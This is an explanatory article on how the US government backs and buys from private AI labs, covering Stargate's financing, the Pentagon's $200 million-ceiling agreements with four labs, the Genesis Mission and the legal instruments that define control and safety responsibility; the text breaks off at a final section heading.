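# Government-backed private AI labs in the United States: Stargate, defense contracts and the Genesis Mission

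## How the US government buys from and backs private AI labs

Since January 2025 the United States government has pursued advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through private companies. Officials have endorsed the companies' building plans, bought access to their models and opened federal research sites to them. The main companies involved are AI labs, private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that develop the most capable models, known as frontier models. In July 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) announced contract awards to all four. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), also includes in its definition of these firms that they study how to use frontier AI and work on its benefits and risks. AI labs are different from the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, such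 as Los Alamos in New Mexico, which are federal institutions, although contractors run most of them.

The United States has a lab-led model, in which private labs own and develop frontier AI while the government supports them, buys from them and sets conditions. In a state-owned project, the government would own the models and decide what to build, as it did with the atomic bomb. In an allied consortium, several governments would share the cost and the decisions.

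American policy has elements of both alternatives. President Donald Trump compared the Genesis Mission, his AI-for-science program, to the Manhattan Project in the executive order that created it, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Japan has since become the program's first international partner, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. The program and the partnership both concern government research, and the companies still own the frontier models.

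"Backing" covers any government support for a private project, whether endorsement, permits, land, purchases, grants, loans or guarantees. These vary widely in what they cost the public and what the government gets in return. A president who praises a data center spends nothing and acquires no rights over it, while an agency that buys a service can hold the seller to a contract.

### The arrangements, January 2025 to December 2026

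Stargate is OpenAI's data center program. Data centers house the specialized chips that labs use to train and run their models. OpenAI announced Stargate at the White House, and the partners named in OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) are companies, including Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave. They raise money from private markets. Oracle sold stock and bonds and arranged financing from vendors to pay for its part, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

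The Pentagon awards went to four labs for "agentic" systems, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision. The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). All four labs with Pentagon awards are among the partners listed in the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). Chipmakers and AI labs have in turn contributed software and computing time to the Genesis Mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

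A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which allows the government to exclude it. The Pentagon made this finding about Anthropic, one of its four awardees. Anthropic challenged the designation in court and lost before a panel of judges (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

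| Date | Arrangement | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Stargate | OpenAI announces $500 billion of investment in 10 gigawatts of US data centers over four years | OpenAI |
| July 14, 2025 | Pentagon awards | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each receive an award with a $200 million ceiling | CDAO |
| November 24, 2025 | Genesis Mission | Trump signs the order and puts the Energy Department in charge of carrying it out | Federal Register |
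| December 18, 2025 | Genesis Mission | The Energy Department announces memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations | Department of Energy |
| September 25, 2026 | Anthropic dispute | A federal appeals court upholds the designation | ABC News |
| October 8, 2026 | Genesis Mission | Companies put $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits into the program's consortium | Wilkinson |
| October 13, 2026 | Anthropic dispute | Anthropic petitions for a rehearing of the 2-1 decision | Morse |
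| November 20, 2026 | Stargate | Oracle declares its contract with OpenAI fully funded | EconoTimes |

### The legal instruments

The kind of agreement an agency signs with a lab largely determines what the agency can demand. Congress sorts the most common kinds by purpose. The U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) requires an agency to use a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire property or services "for the direct benefit or use of the United States Government", as when it orders chatbot accounts for its staff. The agency can then demand the service that the contract describes at the agreed price, but buying access to a model does not make the government its owner. Ordinary procurement contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook of standardized terms. Pentagon officials value these contracts partly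 because they let the buyer see more of the seller's costs.

The Pentagon often prefers an other transaction agreement, a flexible form of agreement that is exempt from the FAR. Negotiators begin with a "blank sheet of paper", according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The Pentagon uses most of these agreements for prototypes, a category that includes new military applications of commercial technology. To sign one, it must meet at least one of four conditions, which DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, sets out:

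- at least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior procurement official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

The "nontraditional" label refers to firms that do not typically do business with the government, but GAO auditors list Microsoft under it, with $1.7 billion in Pentagon obligations through such agreements from fiscal 2021 to 2024.

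The Pentagon may give the makers of a successful prototype a much bigger follow-on production order without a new competition, if it originally chose them by competition. A lab therefore has good reason to want the small first agreement, and the terms officials accept then may be hard to reopen later. Pentagon spending commitments under these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made such agreements the default for programs on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway.

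GAO found that the flexibility of these agreements may attract new suppliers but can weaken oversight of costs, and earlier audits had warned of less accountability and transparency. Ten of the 18 weapons programs GAO examined planned to return to standard contracts for production. The government has only the rights that its negotiators write into such an agreement, so they have to ask for a lab's test results, or for notice before it changes a model, if they want them.

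In a grant, by contrast, the agency transfers money or something else of value so that the recipient can carry out a public purpose, and it expects no substantial involvement in the work. If it does expect substantial involvement, the law calls for a cooperative agreement. In both cases the agency can hold the recipient to the stated purpose, but its main purpose is not to acquire a product for its own use. Loans, loan guarantees and subsidies fall outside both definitions, so a federal guarantee for a data center would rest on other law. The Energy Department also finances Genesis research through awards. The 18 it announced in October 2026 brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The term "Super Intelligence" in that title replaces the "AI" used in earlier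 releases and is not a claim about what the systems can do.

Much of the publicity around Genesis has concerned memoranda of understanding, which the US Treasury defines as documents that outline each party's responsibilities but are not legally binding. As an example of one agency's rules, the US Geological Survey's *Domestic Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) bars officials from using a memorandum to commit money, staff or equipment, or to justify giving the other party a contract. Any project that needs resources requires a further agreement. Memoranda with private parties should also state that the government does not endorse the partner's products.

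The Energy Department writes its own memoranda, and their terms may differ. But OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the two sides will share information, coordinate, and discuss follow-on agreements as projects take shape. Under those terms, OpenAI can decline if the department asks for a model or a test result.

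Joint research needs a firmer arrangement, and in the Genesis order Trump named one option, the cooperative research and development agreement. Under this agreement, a federal laboratory and an outside partner work together on a specified project. The laboratory may contribute staff, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but unlike in a cooperative agreement, it cannot pay the partner. The partner may pay the laboratory. DAU's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* warns agencies against using one simply to buy things.

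The government gets part of its return as rights to inventions. Under the U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements*, a partner may keep title to an invention that its own employee made alone, and in exchange the government normally receives a paid-up license, which the partner cannot revoke, to use the invention for research and other government purposes. For example, if an AI lab's engineer alone devises a better way to simulate a reactor while working with a national laboratory under such an agreement, the lab can own the method and the government can keep using it without further payment.

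Management and operating contracts give the government the most control over the work itself. The contractor runs a research, production or testing site that the government owns or controls. The arrangement dates from the early years of atomic energy, when legislators wanted both a government monopoly on fissionable material and the skill of private industry, according to a Department of Energy guide. Under the FAR's *Management and Operating Contracts* (2026), officials should ensure that the contract gives the government "broad and continuing rights" to take part in technical and managerial decisions. The work is wholly or substantially separate from the contractor's other business, and the agency must review the contract at least every five years. However, the work requires so much expertise and continuity that agencies often struggle to replace a contractor, which weakens the government's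 position.

No AI lab in the table develops its frontier models under that type of contract. The labs encounter it indirectly, when they work with the contractors that run the national laboratories.

### The five parts of control

The instruments differ in so many respects that "control" is too coarse a word for what they confer. It has five parts.

*Ownership* means legal title to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the chips it runs on, or the building that houses the chips. Each can have a different owner. At a Stargate site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centers.

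*Funding*, the money for developing and running the system, gives the payer leverage to the extent that the recipient depends on it. The ceilings on the four Pentagon awards total $800 million, less than 0.2% of the sum OpenAI announced for Stargate. The comparison is rough, because the awards are for services and the Stargate sum is for infrastructure, but it suggests that the Pentagon's money alone would not give it much say over a lab's plans.

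*Direction of development* means deciding what to build, including which data to train on, which abilities to pursue, and when to start on the next model. A large customer can influence these decisions through its orders. A management and operating contract gives the government a written right to take part in them.

*Permitted uses* are the rules on what people may do with a finished model. A lab limits what its customers may do, either by contract or through a general policy. Agencies have rules for their own staff, and the law applies to everyone. These rules can conflict, and the contract may or may not settle which prevails.

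*The power to suspend or exclude* is the power to end the relationship or keep a supplier out. A lab may be able to cut off a customer, and a customer can stop using a product. The government can also bar a supplier from its systems, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A barred supplier can still develop its models and sell them elsewhere.

### The three parts of safety responsibility

Whoever controls a model is not necessarily responsible for its safety. That responsibility consists of the duty to test and report, the authority to decide on release or use, and liability for harm.

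The duty to test and report requires a lab to look for dangerous or faulty behavior in a model and tell someone what it finds. A lab that tests voluntarily may do the same work to the same standard, but it can stop at any time. The CDAO praised frontier companies for pioneering work on the risks of their technology, but that praise doesn't require them to test or report.

The decision to release a model is separate from the decision to use it in a particular place, such as a hospital or a military headquarters. An outside tester may find a serious fault but have no power over either decision. An official may approve a use based on tests that other people ran.

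Liability for harm means having to compensate the injured or face another legal penalty. It does not always fall on whoever made the decision, because a contract can shift losses to another party and some parties may be legally protected from lawsuits.

### A chatbot for an agency

An agency might buy a year's access to a chatbot so that its staff can summarize long case files. In this example, the lab owns the model and a cloud company owns the chips. The agency's fee helps cover the running costs, but investors and other customers paid for most of the development, and the lab's managers decide what the next version will do. The lab's usage policy and the agency's staff rules each forbid certain uses. Either side may be able to end the service, the lab by closing the accounts and the agency by blocking the site.

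Responsibility for safety is divided differently. The lab tested the model for general hazards before releasing it to the public, but not on the agency's case files, which it has never seen. A manager at the agency approved the tool for the office after a short trial. Some months later the lab replaces the model with a newer version, and a summary leaves out a medical letter. A caseworker relies on the summary and wrongly turns down a claim. The manager had approved the earlier version. The contract and the applicable law determine whether the lab, the manager or the caseworker had a duty to test the new one, and which of them must compensate for the loss.

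Real purchases can involve more parties than this. In 2025 the CDAO was giving military headquarters staff access to general-purpose models through an Army workspace that ran on Ask Sage, another supplier's product. The stakes are also higher when a model supports military operations or nuclear research than when it summarizes files. Stargate, the Pentagon awards and the Genesis Mission all raise the question of who can direct, limit or stop the models, and who is accountable for their safety.

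## Stargate: government endorsement, private money

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle beside him. The setting made a private venture look like a government program, but an endorsement alone gives the government no rights. Someone who puts up money or agrees to cover another party's losses can ask for rights in return, but may still have no say over what OpenAI trains on Stargate's chips or whether the work has to stop.

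### The plan of January 2025

SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described Stargate as a new company that planned to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI and to begin deploying $100 billion immediately. Its first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, and Oracle, which rents out computing power.

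According to Nolan's *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?* (2025), SoftBank took responsibility for finance and OpenAI for operations, and Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, would chair the project. The first $100 billion would be private capital. Trump offered to help with emergency declarations, and Nolan expected executive orders to secure enough energy for the sites.

OpenAI and SoftBank each pledged $19 billion for a 40% stake, according to TipRanks' *OpenAI and SoftBank invest $38B in Stargate project*. Their combined $38 billion is less than 8% of the announced total, so the plan relied on other investors and lenders from the start.

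### How separate deals took over the name

Six months later the venture had not closed any data center deals, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. The partners had cut their near-term goal to one small data center by the end of 2025. They reportedly had trouble agreeing on how many data centers to build at sites linked to SB Energy, a SoftBank company that develops power plants and data centers. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to rent 4.5 gigawatts of capacity from Oracle for more than $30 billion a year. OpenAI called that deal a milestone for Stargate, although SoftBank, which held the Stargate trademark, had no part in it.

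OpenAI's definition of Stargate changed too. In July 2025 OpenAI called it its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included its partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave. Heise noted in *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* that OpenAI was by then using the name for sites outside the joint venture.

In September the partners announced five more American sites, three for Oracle to develop and two for SoftBank. The five sites, the first site in Abilene, Texas, and the CoreWeave projects brought planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts and planned investment to over $400 billion within three years, according to SoftBank (2025). The partners said they were on a clear path to securing the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of the year. In October OpenAI added a campus in Michigan and raised its totals to more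 than 8 gigawatts and $450 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank, DigitalBridge, and Stargate*.

*Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, a February 2026 article in The Decoder, reported that the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers. The article summarized reporting by The Information, which cited three people involved. The partners had argued over who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centers, but lenders would not back billion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. OpenAI went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each.

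These bilateral deals divide risk and authority in different ways. Oracle and OpenAI share the extra cost if a project runs late or over budget, and they share any savings. In Milam County, Texas, OpenAI signs a long lease and controls the design of the facility, while SB Energy develops and owns it.

Both accounts can be true, because the September figures were totals of the capacity planned under the bilateral deals, while the February report was about the joint venture. Even so, the partners' forecast was too optimistic. OpenAI missed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts through Oracle and SoftBank by the end of 2025 and turned to Amazon, Google and others for more computing power.

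The change also meant that a stake or board seat in the joint venture would have given the government little control, because the venture was building nothing. Officials who wanted a say over the data centers would have had to negotiate with Oracle, SB Energy and OpenAI, one contract at a time.

### Capacity, owners and lenders in late 2026

Abilene is the only American site with confirmed capacity in operation. On September 10, 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of power for computers, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Based on how long an earlier building took, Epoch AI estimates that the last two were in use by November 1, bringing the total to 824 megawatts and computing power equal to about a million Nvidia H100 chips. But EconoTimes reported that Oracle was still describing construction as close to completion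 on November 20, so 618 megawatts is the safer figure. Even 824 megawatts would be about 8 percent of the 10 gigawatts OpenAI promised.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April survey, found active development at seven American sites with a combined planned capacity of over 9 gigawatts, including power for cooling and lighting. That is comparable to New York City's peak demand. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* and *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* showed no computing power online at either site.

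| Site | Planned capacity (gigawatts) | Developer | Chip owner | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Crusoe | Oracle | Running, nearly complete (November 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Vantage | Oracle | Under construction (November 2026) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | Under construction (September 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SB Energy | SoftBank | Under construction (July 2026) |
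| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Vantage | Oracle | Foundation work (April 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Related Digital | Oracle | Foundation work (April 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Some land cleared (April 2026) |

OpenAI has since made larger plans. In July 2026 it announced a $30 billion, 3.2-gigawatt project in Georgia (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*). In August it agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts for 20 years at a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, and the first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available, so SB Energy and its backers must finance construction first.

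Private investors and lenders provide most of that money, and they charge for the risk. In November 2026 Oracle raised about $9.9 billion from new shares and about $10 billion from notes paying 7% to 8.65% interest. It also expects some customers to pay in advance or supply their own hardware. In late 2025, talks with a key backer of Oracle's roughly $10 billion Michigan project reportedly stalled.

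Some of the companies also own parts of each other. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy in January 2026, according to Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*. OpenAI therefore owns part of SB Energy, its landlord in Pike and Milam counties.

OpenAI has also used the Stargate name abroad. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* (2025) describes three overseas projects as of November 2025. In Abu Dhabi, the technology company G42 was building a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. In Norway, Nscale and Aker planned an initial 230 megawatts, with OpenAI as the main customer. The project in Argentina had only a letter of intent, for up to 500 megawatts.

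### The dispute over a federal backstop

In early November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the borrowing behind AI data centers. Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. The lender takes less risk and so accepts a lower interest rate. Friar said guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing", according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025).

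Friar soon withdrew the idea and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI" (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). On November 7, Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) quoted unnamed officials as saying that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop.

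Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company neither has nor wants government guarantees for its data centers. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories but had not formally applied, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*.

Altman's denial did not rule out other kinds of public money. Tom's Hardware noted in *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* that OpenAI had also submitted a policy document proposing that AI data centers should qualify for federal manufacturing incentives. A tax credit costs the Treasury revenue even if the data center thrives, whereas a guarantee costs it money only if the borrower defaults, though the bill may then be very large.

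Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to both. In a letter of November 18, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she asked the White House whether it planned to "prop up" AI companies with taxpayers' money. In a follow-up released by Senator Warren's office (2026), she accepted that the government should use tax credits and loan guarantees to support critical industries, but complained that OpenAI seemed to want the public to carry the risk of failure while investors and executives kept the profits. Her complaint reflects a broader worry that a few AI companies will become too important to fail.

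In August 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, gave a private guarantee for the Pike County campus. Nvidia's payments are capped at $105 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. The guarantee covers land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts, and it takes effect if OpenAI stops paying rent or defaults on the lease in insolvency. Nvidia then pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and whatever the owners recover from a new tenant or a sale. In a hypothetical case where the guaranteed value is $40 billion and a new tenant's lease brings in $30 billion, Nvidia would pay $10 billion. It could claim that money back from OpenAI, although a bankrupt OpenAI might be unable to repay it.

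In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's computing equipment, and if OpenAI defaults, Nvidia may take over the lease or help find another tenant. Nvidia could also extend its support to the whole campus, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). A federal guarantor could have negotiated its own conditions, such as safety tests. The administration protected taxpayers from the risk by ruling out a backstop, but it also gave up the chance to set such conditions.

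### What the government supplied and what it did not

The Pike County campus has received the most federal help. In June 2026 a federal council accepted it into FAST-41, a program that coordinates environmental reviews across agencies and publishes a timetable for them. The program doesn't waive any environmental law or guarantee approval. State regulators also review the project, and in July Ohio's environmental agency reportedly found a water-quality filing incomplete and asked for more information.

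Under its energy policy, the Trump administration offers the companies faster construction and asks them to pay for their own power. SB Energy has committed to spend $4.2 billion on transmission lines with the utility AEP Ohio, and to cut its electricity use or supply backup power in emergencies, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The department is also leasing federal land for part of the campus, on terms that include paying for a faster cleanup of the old uranium plant there.

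A tariff deal with Japan helped Stargate indirectly. In 2025 Trump agreed to charge a 15% tariff on most Japanese imports instead of the 25% he had threatened, and Japan pledged up to $550 billion for projects in the United States. This includes $33.3 billion for gas-fired power in Ohio, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Stargate's largest campus needs the power plant that this money would fund.

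The Japanese deal complicates the claim that the government has no ownership in these projects. Under the memorandum that Power Magazine described, an American committee recommends projects, and the president alone chooses which ones to ask Japan to fund. The United States then sets up and controls a company for each project. The two governments split the cash equally until Japan has recovered an agreed sum, after which 90% goes to the United States. If the Ohio plant follows these terms, Washington will have a large financial interest in it and some control, but those rights would cover only the electricity supply, not the data center, the chips or the models.

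Diplomacy thus helped finance an American site. Washington's role in the overseas projects is harder to establish. Converge Digest lists only companies as partners in Abu Dhabi, Norway and Argentina, which rules out a formal US government stake but not undisclosed help.

The US government was not among Stargate's first shareholders, and the partners gave it no role in running the venture. Trump's support came with no published conditions on AI safety. The day before the announcement, he revoked an order by President Joe Biden that aimed to reduce AI's risks to consumers, workers and national security. The commitments that the Energy Department published for Pike County concern electricity bills, cleanup, jobs and the grid, and none of them requires OpenAI to test a model or report the results.

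### Can the president steer it?

President Trump's announcement of Stargate does not by itself show that the federal government can steer the project. That conclusion would also require that the companies are building what he announced, that they need something federal officials can refuse, and that officials can use that refusal to influence the models themselves.

The companies' project has a different legal form from the venture Trump announced. Builders began clearing land for its flagship site in Abilene in May 2024, almost eight months before the White House announcement, according to Epoch AI. The companies have also changed their plans for their own reasons. OpenAI and Oracle dropped a large expansion at Abilene in early 2026, and OpenAI's Sachin Katti said the company "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations", according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI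 drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Microsoft has since taken up an adjacent site.

How much the companies need from Washington depends on the site. In Pike County they need federal permits, so federal officials could delay the project or stop parts of it. OpenAI acknowledges that the project depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. In Shackelford County the crucial permit came from Texas, which in November 2026 approved 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 megawatts to power the campus. An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the site needs. Texas had just ended a two-month pause on permits for data center gas plants, and governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised another pause during the campaign, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026).

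Local opposition has also had effects. Lordstown has banned future data centers. In November 2026 voters across the country approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI infrastructure, and Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data center construction. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to publish construction plans and noise projections before it builds, and to stop using nondisclosure agreements with local officials, apart from narrow protections for security and trade secrets. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company also repeated an earlier promise to pay for its own electricity and grid upgrades. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to voters. The promises are voluntary and address effects on neighbors, not AI safety.

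The argument is weakest when applied to OpenAI's models. An official who denies a permit over wetland damage can keep OpenAI from getting a building, but gains no right to choose its training data or decide when it releases a model. OpenAI could also move some of the work to other sites or to the cloud companies it already pays. A long delay would still slow OpenAI's progress, because it wants the Ohio campus partly for training frontier models.

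A president can also influence companies without any formal right to. In September 2025 Stargate's partners publicly credited Trump's leadership and policies for the project's speed, and in August 2026 OpenAI thanked the administration for its help in Ohio. Companies that will need more permits have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the president, and they might agree to a private request that no contract requires. This influence is hard for outsiders to see, and it lasts only as long as the companies want something from the president.

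## What the Pentagon's AI contracts buy

The federal government has no stake in Stargate, but the Pentagon is a customer of the AI labs and can write its demands into their contracts. What it can get depends on how much it pays and what the labs will hand over. In its 2025 awards, the Pentagon committed far less money than the amounts in the headlines, and the labs kept their models.

### Four ceilings of $200 million

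The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a prototype other transaction agreement under which OpenAI would develop frontier AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the military's office work. Anthropic, Google and xAI received agreements in nearly identical words a month later, according to the department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), which lists xAI's award under the company name AIQ Phase LLC.

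Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, the most the Pentagon can spend without changing the agreement. At signing, officials obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 to each lab. That is about $8 million in all, or 1% of the combined ceilings. The total would reach $800 million only if the Pentagon exercised every option to order more work. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* cautioned that this "isn't guaranteed", and the labs cannot require it.

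Public records show almost no increase since then, at least for OpenAI. As of March 31, 2026, the procurement database HigherGov listed $1,999,999 in total obligations to OpenAI, one dollar more than at the start, although the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. Such a small increase is odd because OpenAI and the Pentagon had amended the agreement in February to cover classified networks. Payments for that work may run through another contract or not appear in public databases, so the figure is better read as a minimum.

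Other parts of the military also buy from the labs. In October 2025, US Cyber Command signed a one-year, $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training" and committed the full amount, according to HigherGov. That is more than the public record shows was committed under the $200 million agreement.

### From prototype to production

HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as competed, so a successful prototype could go into production without a new competition.

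That first competition can be informal. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) describes the "commercial solutions opening", in which the Pentagon sets out a problem and companies pitch solutions in short papers, slides or video demonstrations. Officials can pick several winners, and because the procedure counts as competitive, they can later move any of them into production. A winning company avoids much of the accounting the government normally requires to show that a price is fair. Its rivals have little chance to protest, and it is unclear how far they could challenge the award in court.

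Follow-on contracts can be large. The June 2025 notice that announced OpenAI's award also listed a Navy contract worth up to $96 million for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. The Navy awarded it without competition, under the exception for production that follows a prototype agreement, and committed $30 million immediately.

Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Barack Obama, encouraged other transaction agreements in some cases. But he told the Bulletin that they risk corruption and badly written contracts that make it hard to hold a supplier to account.

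### Models, engineers and briefings

The Pentagon pays to adapt the labs' existing commercial models for military work, an approach it calls "commercial-first". It often uses these models through another company's software, such as the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for battlefield awareness and target recognition. The CDAO was already providing models inside Maven and the Pentagon's Advana data platform when it announced the 2025 awards.

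The agreements also cover much advice. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. All four labs agreed to provide their best language models, brief officials on how those models perform and what future ones may do, forecast the risks of coming models, and join the military in tabletop exercises, which simulate real-world scenarios. In return, the Pentagon may brief the labs on missions and threats and give them test data drawn from military tasks.

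This exchange gives the Pentagon some influence over development. The contracts envisage "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, and the military's briefings can inform what the labs build and release. But the labs can still decide to build something other than what the Pentagon needs. The Pentagon also depends on the companies selling it the models for much of this information. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that labs' risk forecasts have offered little evidence and tend to stress the risks that suit the companies.

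The Pentagon is also buying help from engineers. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI place staff in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, to help the military install and use the company's system. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported a similar offer from xAI of engineers with government clearances. These engineers help the Pentagon get more out of the models, but they also make it more reliant on the supplier's staff.

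The labs also offer special versions of their models. OpenAI (2025) promised custom models for national security "on a limited basis" and said that every use must comply with its policies. Anthropic has a line called Claude Gov, and xAI planned custom models for classified settings.

The Pentagon has come closest to shaping a model's behavior through adaptation. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found a clause in the released papers seeking an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI said that it had rejected this language and that the Pentagon removed it before signing. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. None of the released papers is marked as a draft, so outsiders would find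 it hard to settle the dispute. The papers do show that the Pentagon wanted a model that refused less often and had to ask OpenAI for one.

### What the Pentagon does not own

When the Pentagon buys access to an AI model, the lab by default keeps the weights, chooses the training data and can retire the version the Pentagon uses. The lab still owns the model even when a copy runs on a government network. To keep a version or retrain it, the Pentagon needs a license that permits this.

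The Intercept reported no transfer of model weights to the Pentagon, but the government heavily redacted many of the documents, so the labs may have granted rights that outsiders cannot see.

The Pentagon has since told its contracting officers to think harder about such rights. In August 2025 it published *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, a 15-page supplement to its general intellectual property guide. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* traces the concern to older weapons. The Air Force wanted to be able to maintain its C-17 transport aircraft at government depots, but it lacked rights to the necessary technical data, and some suppliers declined to provide it. In 2006 the GAO warned that the Pentagon has the most bargaining power early in a purchase, before it depends on the product.

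The supplement applies that lesson to AI. It lists aims a program may have, such as maintaining a system without depending on the contractor, retraining a model on new data, letting the government or another company modify it, and moving it to other platforms. Officials who expect to retrain or move a model should plan how to secure rights to its training data, weights and documentation. They should also consider whether they are buying a product or a service, since a customer who only sends requests to a lab's servers may be unable to alter the model.

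Trope counts nine references to retraining in the supplement and argues that the document never settles who would do the work. It could be the lab, the Pentagon or a rival contractor, and each would need different rights. A lab may refuse to let anyone else retrain its model, which is its most valuable asset, or charge heavily for permission. It may also worry about what a retrained model would be used for, because the supplement links access to the weights with the ability to change a model's behavior. In Trope's example, the military could take a system built for aerial reconnaissance and retrain it to select targets and justify launching a missile. Some developers may decide not to bid because of these concerns.

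The supplement also appeared after all four labs had signed, which weakened the Pentagon's position. Officials who wanted to follow it would have had to reopen existing agreements or bargain over later ones. Because the supplement is guidance to the Pentagon's own staff, it gives the Pentagon no rights against a lab that has not agreed to them.

Lack of access can make a model harder to judge and to change. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data from proprietary systems to vet them and monitor their performance.

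### The program by late 2026

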